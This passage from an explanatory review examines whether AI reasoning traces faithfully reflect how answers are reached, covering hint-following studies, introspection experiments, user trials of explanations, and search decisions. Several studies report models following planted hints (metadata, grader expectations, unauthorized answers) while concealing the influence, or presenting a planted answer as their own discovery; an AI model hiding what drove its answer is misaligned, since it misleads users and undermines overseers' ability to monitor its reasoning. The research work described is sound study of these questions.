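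Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer, making 41,832 runs in total. In 10,276 cases, the hint changed the model's answer to the one it pointed to. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the reasoning traces in these cases relied on the hint openly, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

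The kind of hint mattered almost as much as the model:

| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers whose trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

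The traces were least faithful when the hints resembled ordinary conversation. Users often tell a system what an expert thinks or remind it of something it wrote earlier, but they seldom give it a stolen answer key. An average over all five kinds of hint may therefore make the traces look more faithful than they would be in everyday use.

The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used a second scoring method, which first searched each trace for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This method counted 97.3% of the traces as acknowledging the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. A model can mention the professor's opinion in its trace, write that it will work through the problem independently, and then give the professor's answer. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, although the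 reader doesn't learn that the opinion determined the answer.

These difficulties make it hard to compare studies. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change an uncertain model's answer. Each question had three wrong options, so about a third of accidental changes to a wrong answer would land on the hinted one. In those cases, a trace that left out the hint would be faithful. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance, and by counting only questions that the model first answered correctly.

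Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026). They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, and planted a wrong answer as a hint in the metadata around each one. They counted how often a model gave the planted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer without the hint. The difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. Concealed influence therefore remains common in some recent models, at least when following the hint takes no effort.

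### When the written reasoning does real work

The results change when following the hint requires a calculation. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 that a model cannot hide reasoning that it needs to write down. If the model can settle on an answer before it writes anything, the trace may be a justification added afterwards. But when the problem is too hard for that, the model has to write the intermediate steps in the trace, where a reader can see them.

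Dhoot and colleagues tested this by hiding the planted answer behind a small code. One hint gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which points to option C. With coded hints, the rate at which models followed a hint without revealing it fell close to the no-hint rate for most models. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 38 points above the no-hint rate to 5 points above it. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the coded hints, but its traces almost always showed the decoding.

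This is encouraging, although the experiment cannot show why models followed fewer of the coded hints. They may have been unable to decode the hints silently, or less inclined to use a suspicious clue once they had to work through it in writing. The difficulty of a hint also varied by model. Most of the models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 decoded hints of this kind almost as well when it had to answer immediately.

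Models tended to write out the steps for decoding a hint even when they could have decoded it silently. The rate at which a model followed a coded hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made writing out the steps a habit. If so, different training could remove the habit and make traces less informative without changing what the models can do.

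Many everyday questions are easy in this sense. Recalling the date of a rent cap doesn't require a long calculation, so a model can arrive at July early, and the reasons it then writes in its trace may play no part in the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that calls such reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing long after it has committed to an answer. The tool-call experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues also suggest this, since a classifier could predict the decision before the trace began. A trace is more likely to be informative when the system has to combine several facts, for example when it uses a law's transitional rules to work out whether the law covers a lease signed last year.

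Even a trace that sets out a full calculation may not be the source of the answer. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, asked three small open models to multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. For 47 × 36, the partial products are 282 and 1,410, and the answer is 1,692. The researchers then altered one of the partial products while the model was writing. If 282 becomes 285 and the model writes 1,695, it is using the altered number. If it still writes 1,692, the answer came from somewhere else, probably memory.

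They used the outcomes to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates which of these two things the model is doing. In 23.6% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 15.8% for Gemma2-9B, the written sum was consistent, so a reader checking the arithmetic would again find nothing wrong, but the probe indicated that the model had recalled the answer.

Hong and colleagues extended the comparison to questions with an intermediate fact, such as the name of someone's spouse, and to planted hints. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the models' written reasoning and the probe ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. When the probe indicated that a hint had influenced Llama 3.1 or Gemma2, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 23% to 29% of cases. The probes were 83% to 91% accurate, so some of the disagreement may come from probe errors.

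### Training models to report more faithfully

Hong and colleagues then used the probe to train the models. One method rewarded a reply for being correct and gave an equal bonus if the written reasoning agreed with the probe. Another trained the model only on replies whose reasoning agreed with the probe. The best method for each model and task raised the agreement score by about a quarter on average, with little or no loss of accuracy.

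On the multiplication problems, training brought the computation closer to the written steps. Among the cases where training brought the two into agreement, altering a partial product changed the output 72% of the time, compared with 29% before. The models also became more accurate, with Qwen3-8B rising from 76.3% to 84.7% under the best method. On the other two tasks, the models reached their answers in much the same way as before but described the process more accurately. On hinted questions, Qwen3-8B improved most often by no longer crediting hints that had not influenced it. Crediting a source that played no part is also unfaithful, and a test that rewards only acknowledgements would miss this error.

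A model trained to agree with a probe might learn only to satisfy the probe. The researchers checked for this with the altered partial products and with a second measurement tool on each task, which also showed improvement. But they tested only models with eight or nine billion parameters, on short, artificial problems. Improvements carried over between hinted questions and questions with an intermediate fact, but not from either to multiplication. A single round of training is therefore unlikely to make a model's explanations faithful in general.

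Ordinary training can also affect faithfulness unintentionally. Dhoot and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. After training on example replies, the model gave the planted answer 19% of the time and concealed the influence in 43% of those cases. In some traces it openly described the conflict. In one, it calculated C, found B listed in the metadata, and wrote "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse replies, it gave the planted answer 15% of the time but concealed the influence in 57% of those cases, sometimes presenting the planted answer as its own discovery. The study covers one family of models and one set of questions, but it shows that a model can become harder to mislead while becoming less open about what influenced it.

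### Whether a model can report its own internal states

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) directly tested whether a model also has information about itself that an outsider lacks. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same record of that behaviour for both. The first model predicted better in every pairing, by more than chance would explain. The two should have predicted equally well if past behaviour were all that mattered.

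This is evidence of some privileged access, but not necessarily access to reasons. A model can predict what it would answer by running much of the computation that would produce the answer, just as a person can tell whether they would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it. Both can do this without knowing what caused the response, which is what the tenant is asking about.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered models' internal states and checked whether their reports changed. For a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when it was asked about dust and subtracted its average activations when it was asked about other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A report counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection before writing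 the word and then named the right concept, which rules out the model having simply read its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failure, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model denied any injected thought but then remarked that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The prompt had told the model that injections were possible. When Lindsey instead asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent the further details they give about an injection.

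Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on Sarkar's argument. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's account must have depended on its earlier internal state. But its claim that the word was intentional was still wrong, because Lindsey had inserted it.

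*Latent Introspection* (2026) supports the view that information about earlier processing remains available. The experimenters injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the text gave no clue about the injection. The model's responses still carried some information about which concept had been injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also kept the text fixed while changing internal states, and found evidence that the changes caused the model's reports.

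Critics think these results may show less than the word "introspection" suggests. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) suggests that a model may only be detecting that something is abnormal, and notes that models cannot reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input. Detecting an anomaly would help the tenant little, because a model can produce a wrong date without anything abnormal happening. The injected patterns are also artificial, and nobody has shown that a model that can name them can also explain its ordinary answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed and any such ability narrow. It also cites experiments from the 1970s in which people, too, confidently explained their choices with reasons that had not caused them.

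The evidence is enough to reject the claim that grounded self-reports are impossible. Sarkar's practical warning still holds, because a reader cannot tell a grounded report from an invented one. Sarkar proposes that a system asked to explain itself should say that it is incapable of explaining its own behaviour, then give arguments for and against its answer. "Incapable" is too strong, and it would be more accurate for the system to say that the reasons were written afterwards and may not describe what produced the answer. The arguments could still help the tenant, who mainly needs to know whether July is right and can check a legal argument without knowing where it came from.

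### What a reader of the summary misses

Many products show a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself, and the summary can omit a real influence that the trace mentions. In Young's study, the typical trace ranged from about 800 to 3,800 tokens depending on the model. A summary of a few lines has to leave out most of that, which may include a brief sentence that matters. For example, "The model compared its calculation with the information provided and chose B" would be a fair summary of the OLMo trace quoted above, but it omits that the calculation had given C.

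A summary can also make the reasoning look more orderly than it was by removing abandoned attempts, doubts and changes of direction. Readers often need these details to judge how firmly the answer rests on the stated reasons. If the trace never mentioned an influence, an accurate summary won't mention it either. Suppose traces include a mention of an influence 70% of the time, and summaries keep 40% of those mentions. The reader would then learn about the influence in only 28% of cases.

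Final answers omit much of this information. Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is a rough measure, and short answers have less room to mention the hint. Still, a user of such a model could read every answer and never learn about a hint that its trace had discussed.

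An account can also mislead by leaving out something that went wrong. Suppose the official page on the rent cap failed to load, and the model answered from an older article without mentioning the failure. Every reason it gave might be accurate, but the tenant would still believe the answer rested on the best available source. Ordinary software can record a failed page load, unlike the cause of a decision, so the interface could report the failure even when the model does not.

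## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

An explanation can misdescribe how an answer was reached and still help people check it. The schoolbook steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for adding 36 and 59 were not the ones it had used, but they still show that the sum is 95. Likewise, if the system quotes a clause of the rent law that sets the date at 1 July, the tenant can look for that clause in the law, whether or not it influenced the answer.

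Fok and Weld (2023) generalise this defence in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's answer only as far as it lets them verify the answer, and that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. For example, the weights of a large linear model may give insight into how it reached a prediction, but nobody could use them to check whether the prediction is right.

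### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If a program reports only that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, for many problems in computer science, nobody knows a fast way to find a solution, but a proposed solution is quick to check.

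The check works in only one direction, because a path that runs through a wall doesn't show that the maze has no other way out. It also fails if the question changes slightly. If a maze has three exits and the program names the nearest, a path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a quoted clause can prove to the tenant that the law specifies 1 July without ruling out a later amendment that moved the date. Searching for amendments may be most of the work of answering the question.

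The defence therefore holds only if checking the explanation takes less effort than answering the question from scratch, and if the reader knows enough to recognise a correct solution. The explanation need not be complete, since a line covering 90% of the path would still save time. But many explanations save no time. A program might label a film review positive and highlight the enthusiastic opening sentences that led it to do so, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. Even if the highlights were faithful, the reader would still have to read the whole review to find the mistake.

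Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations and note whether people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The combination did better in all five tests where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer. It also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did as well when shown only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

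In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answers affects how often people accept wrong ones. When the task was harder, people used the explanations more and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid a bonus for doing the task properly. Someone may therefore accept a wrong answer because checking it did not seem worth the effort, even if the explanation did not convince them.

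### Judging answers that people cannot check

Explanations might do harm when readers can't check an answer, because they then have little to judge it by except how convincing the text sounds. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) created this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, expecting them to be able to follow an argument about such a problem but not to solve it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four of the eight correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

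The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, another saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. The other two groups saw post-hoc explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote from the question and R1's answer. One of these groups saw only reasons why the answer was correct, while the other saw two-sided explanations, with reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not.

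| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

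The paper also reports precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. These imply slightly different rates. Because half of the answers were wrong,

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the one-sided explanation, this is 0.750 × 0.438 / 0.562, or about 58%. The same calculation gives 53% with no explanation, 55% with the trace, 52% with the summary and 47% with the two-sided explanation. The acceptance gaps become 7.5 points with no explanation, 16.5 with the one-sided explanation, 20.7 with the trace, 12.6 with the summary and 20.8 with the two-sided explanation. In both sets of figures, every kind of explanation gives a wider gap than no explanation, and the full trace ties with the two-sided explanation.

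The results in the table above don't fit well with the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided explanation is closer to the paper's description because it raised acceptance of both, but it did so more for right answers. Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by their own figures, false trust was lower with each of the four kinds of explanation (40.9% to 43.9%) than with no explanation (47.3%).

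The significance tests do not settle the question, because they compare every other group with the two-sided group and never compare the trace with no explanation. People who saw the two-sided explanation made more correct judgements than those who saw none (p = 0.032), and were less likely to accept a wrong answer than those who saw the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the dozen comparisons of this kind in the paper. Accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided explanation than with none, but the paper's interval for this simple difference runs from −2.6 to 17.0. The trace and the two-sided explanation did not differ significantly in accuracy or acceptance.

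Each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if the judgements were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two acceptance gaps would be about 19 points, and the largest increase in the gap in the table is less than 15 points. The experiment therefore can't show that any of the explanations helped, but it gives no good reason to think that traces only persuade people to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

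A reasoning trace might help even someone who cannot solve the problem judge the answer, because the model writes it while working and it may show signs of difficulty. Participants rated whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. The published rates imply that 45% of answers with traces rated helpful were wrong, compared with 56% of those with traces rated unhelpful. With the one-sided explanation, the shares were 49% and 53%. These differences could be due to chance, but they would also be expected if traces become harder to follow when the model has difficulty with a problem, while explanations written to defend an answer read equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong.

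People rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. The model that wrote the one-sided explanation had seen only the question and R1's final answer, not how R1 reached it. Participants probably rated how clearly the text explained the problem. If so, such ratings are a poor measure of whether an explanation helps users understand the system.

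### Arguments, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers do better with an argument for an answer or with links for checking it. They gave 308 people difficult two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional system called Theta, four of them wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links before giving their own answer.

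| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The gaps are negative because the wrong answers to the chosen questions tended to sound more likely than the right ones. Without links, the explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 4.6, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Links raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, a significant difference. When people already had links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong ones by almost 9, which reversed much of the drop in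 acceptance of wrong answers that links had produced.

Whether links alone are the better design depends on how often the system is wrong. On these figures, adding the explanation gains 6.5 correct decisions for every 100 right answers and loses 8.7 for every 100 wrong ones. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, the explanation would lead to more correct decisions once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Anything else that encouraged people to agree with the system would also do so if the system were accurate enough. Fok and Weld object to measures of reliance that ignore this point. They argue that if a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, the person should accept its answer when in doubt, even if it turns out to be wrong.

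The links seem to have helped, although people seldom opened them. Participants opened at least one in 26% of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% for those who had none. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. The linked pages were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for systems that cite poor sources.

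Kim and colleagues found that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With no explanation, they accepted about 73%. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference.

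### When the evidence is on the screen

An earlier paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared explanations with the documents they were based on. In its experiment, 80 people marked difficult claims as true or false. People with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read ten Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time and took about two and a half minutes per claim. Those who read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation were right 74% of the time and took about one minute.

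Despite the equal averages, the groups differed greatly when ChatGPT was wrong. People who read its explanation were then right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for those with the passages. When ChatGPT was right, those three figures were 87%, 61% and 79%. Since each claim had only two possible verdicts, these figures also give acceptance gaps. People who read the explanation agreed with 87% of right verdicts and 65% of wrong ones, a gap of 22 points. People with the passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, but they reached the same one in 79% of cases where it was right and 46% where it was wrong, a gap of 33 points. With no help, the gap was 10 points. The explanation therefore made people more likely to accept ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, but also better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones than people with no help. The passages helped people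 tell them apart even better, but took longer to read.

Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. People agreed with wrong explanations less often, but they were no more accurate overall than with the passages. An argument against a true claim can be visibly bad. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's argument against it was that astronomers know of 14 moons, which clearly supports the claim.

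In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) varied only the explanation and kept the evidence available throughout. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two source documents that participants could open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

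| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. However, 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with only a little over half of those with either kind of explanation. Participants with explanations apparently used them as summaries, and still told right verdicts from wrong ones about as well as the others. The experiment had no group without documents, so it did not measure how much the documents helped. The gaps are also hard to compare with those in other studies, because people who were unsure could choose more research instead of calling the verdict wrong.

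The explanations of uncertainty came from a method that Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, designed to be faithful to the model's prediction process. For a claim that a windmill can never repay the energy used to build it, one explanation stated that the AI was less certain because the words "expended to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim. That may describe the model well, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether windmills repay the energy used to build them. The explanation of the verdict quoted a document stating that a windmill on a good site could do so in three years or less, which a reader can check. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory or hard to follow, but the two groups made similar decisions, perhaps because both could read the documents.

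### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. If an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5, researchers can correctly report either that it increased overreliance or that it improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Reporting both acceptance rates would remove this confusion, but real differences between the studies would remain.

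Whether an explanation saves any work depends on the task. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model divide its reasoning into steps that a reader could check one at a time, with links between steps that depended on each other. The 80 participants judged answers to short mathematical word problems. Those who saw the divided version rated it easier to use and more useful than the other group rated ordinary reasoning. But they judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The divided version was about three times as long because each step had to repeat its context. If many adults can solve a problem in a minute or two, reading the divided version may take longer than solving it. The same format might save work on a longer problem, such as a tax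 calculation with 30 steps.

Explanations also help some readers more than others. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. People who said they knew the answer judged correctly most often with no explanation (80%), compared with 62% with the two-sided explanation. People who said they might solve it given time did best with the two-sided explanation (64%) and worst with none (47%). Those who said they could not solve it were right 47% of the time with no explanation and between 57% and 59% with the trace, its summary or the two-sided explanation. The group who said they knew the answer made few judgements, so the ordering within it may be due to chance. Still, a list of possible mistakes could plausibly unsettle someone who had already worked out the answer and help someone who had no idea where to look.

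The reasons listed against an answer may not include a real mistake. For one correct exam answer, they included the possibility that the model had forgotten to halve a result or got a sign wrong, but it had done neither. A two-sided explanation of the rent-cap date might warn the tenant that a later amendment could have changed it. That would be worth checking, but the system could give the same warning about almost any law, so the warning would not be evidence that this date was wrong.

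Finally, a reader can catch an error from the text alone only if the error is visible there. Suppose the tenant reads that the law passed on 3 March and takes effect 90 days later, on 1 July. Counting the days gives 1 June, so the tenant can tell that something is wrong without knowing housing law. Now suppose the explanation states that section 12 sets the date at 1 July, when section 12 actually gives 1 January. The tenant can find that error only by checking the law. More capable models probably contradict themselves less often, so a larger share of their errors is likely to be of this second kind.

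## Can a system show why it searched, or why it did not?

The tenant cannot find an error like the wrong date for section 12 by rereading the answer, but a search that fetches the law might reveal it. The tenant therefore benefits from knowing whether the system searched, and knowing why it did or did not could help them decide whether to request a search.

### When a search is worth its cost

A simple cost-benefit rule gives a standard for judging the decision. A system should search when

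(chance of being right after a search − chance of being right from memory) × value of a right answer > cost of the search

The value of a right answer is how much better off the user is with it than with a wrong one. The downsides of searching include its price, the waiting time and any risk from sending private details to a search engine.

Suppose the system has a 70% chance of giving the right date from memory and a 90% chance after a search, and a wrong date would waste an hour of the tenant's time. Searching saves an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, so if the search takes 20 seconds, the system should search. For the capital of France, both chances are close to 100%, so a search would gain almost nothing. Searching can also make the answer less accurate. If the search engine tends to return outdated pages, a system that would have been right 95% of the time from memory might be right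 only 90% of the time after searching.

A search usually costs little. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), which Kale updated with tests run in August 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both charged developers $10 per 1,000 searches. GPT-5 mini answered 783 questions about facts that predated the end of its training, and chose to search on 607 of them. It answered 244 of those 607 correctly with search off and 464 with search on. Its 844 searches cost $8.44, or about 4 cents for each additional correct answer. The company offering the system usually pays for searches, while the user suffers from a wrong answer, so a company that considers only its own costs may search less often than its users would want.

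The rule is hard to apply because the system must estimate the benefit of a search before running it. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes need, or whether the model would do badly without help, from utility, or how much the search would improve the answer. Both depend on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the search engine returns and how well the model uses it.

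They measured both by having models answer each question with and without search. In one task, GPT-5.5 described 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chats. It scored 0.85 out of 1 for factual accuracy when it never searched, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Picking the better option for each question in hindsight would have raised the score to 0.94, with searches on only 39% of questions. Some of that gap is luck, because picking the better of two scores that vary by chance raises the average even if searching makes no difference. But searching clearly had mixed effects. For GPT-OSS-120B, it improved 44% of the answers that had been poor or middling and worsened 32% of those that had been good.

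"I searched because I didn't know" only partly justifies a search, because it shows that the system needed information but not that searching was likely to help.

### What each kind of system could truthfully display

Fixed rules are the easiest to explain. If the tenant selects search from a menu, the interface can display "you asked for a search". If the software searches whenever a question contains the word "today", the interface can show that word as the reason.

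Other systems search when the model's confidence is low. FLARE, a method from 2023, had a model draft its next sentence and searched if the model gave any word in the draft a low probability. Suppose the draft says that the cap begins in July, and the model gave "July" a probability of 0.4, below the threshold of 0.6. The interface could truthfully display "searched because the model was unsure of the month", which would also show the tenant what to check. But if the model was only unsure whether to write "begins" or "starts", a truthful reason would not help the tenant.

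A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In Kale's tests of four models, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 8 to 14 percentage points with search off, and by 17 to 27 points with search on. The models became overconfident when search was on. A system that uses stated confidence to decide whether to search should therefore probably ask for it before giving the model access to search.

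Self-RAG, also from 2023, trained a model to write a special marker when it should retrieve documents. Software can log the marker exactly, but the log does not show why the model wrote it.

Many newer systems learn when to search by trial and error, with rewards for right answers. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these, Search-R1, searched on every question in a test, so the only true reason it could display is that it always searches. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such training, describes another method, CoBRA, which compares results with and without a tool and rewards the model accordingly. This is close to the cost-benefit rule, but the comparison happens during training. When the tenant asks a question, the system could truthfully report at most that training had favoured searching on similar questions.

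AdaSearch makes deciding whether to search a separate step. Lin and colleagues trained a model to answer questions both with and without search. They then had it answer each training question several times without search, and labelled the question answerable from memory if at least half the answers were right. Using these labels, they trained the model to reason about whether it could answer from memory and to end with "yes" or "no". After a "yes", the model is prompted to answer from memory. After a "no", it gets a prompt that lets it search.

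The software acts on this verdict, so "searched because the model judged that it could not answer from memory" accurately describes the last step. The reasoning before the verdict may still be unfaithful. Lin and colleagues asked two AI judges whether the model had explicitly reasoned about its own knowledge and reached a clear judgement. One judge found that it had in 44% of cases and the other in 48%, compared with about 7% for Search-R1. These figures measure whether the text contains a reason, not whether the reason affected the verdict. Lin and colleagues also trained a version to give the verdict without reasoning, and its decisions were only slightly worse, which suggests that the written reasons may not have mattered much.

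The verdict can also be wrong. With a small Qwen model, AdaSearch answered 36.0% of questions correctly, compared with 38.1% for Search-R1 and 23.1% for a model trained without search. It made over a third fewer searches than Search-R1, but when its verdict was that it could answer from memory, it was right only 45% of the time. Showing users the message "No search needed: the model knows this" would have described the verdict accurately but misled most of the people who relied on it. The models were small and the scoring accepted only exact matches, so a leading model would probably do better.

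### The same question in different products

Commercial products usually combine training with written instructions about when to search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. An AI judge scored the factual accuracy of the answers out of 5. The scores below cover only the prompts for which each model chose to search.

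| Model | Prompts searched (of 1,000) | Accuracy with search | Accuracy with search disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

The explanation "This question needed a search" is partly about the product, because Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT. Searching made Claude's answers a little more complete but slightly lowered their average accuracy score.

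Amani and colleagues then gave OpenAI models each other's search instructions, which others had extracted and published online. The model o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts with its own instructions and on 169 with those of o4-mini. The instructions affected how often each model searched, but the choice of model had a larger effect. If o4-mini searches on a prompt only under its own instructions, an explanation that mentions the question but not the instructions is incomplete.

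A model's own report of what it knows does not reliably explain why it searched or did not search, either. Wu and colleagues asked models whether they knew an answer or needed help, without mentioning tools, and then observed whether they searched when they could. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. An interface that displayed "I searched because I didn't know the answer" after each of its searches would therefore sometimes contradict the model's own report.

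### Old knowledge or the word "recent"?

A system could plausibly explain many of its searches by saying, "I searched because my knowledge may be out of date." *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) provides some evidence on whether this explanation is true. The researchers gave five commercial products 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was after the models' training had ended, as far as the researchers knew. One was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were general questions, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms.

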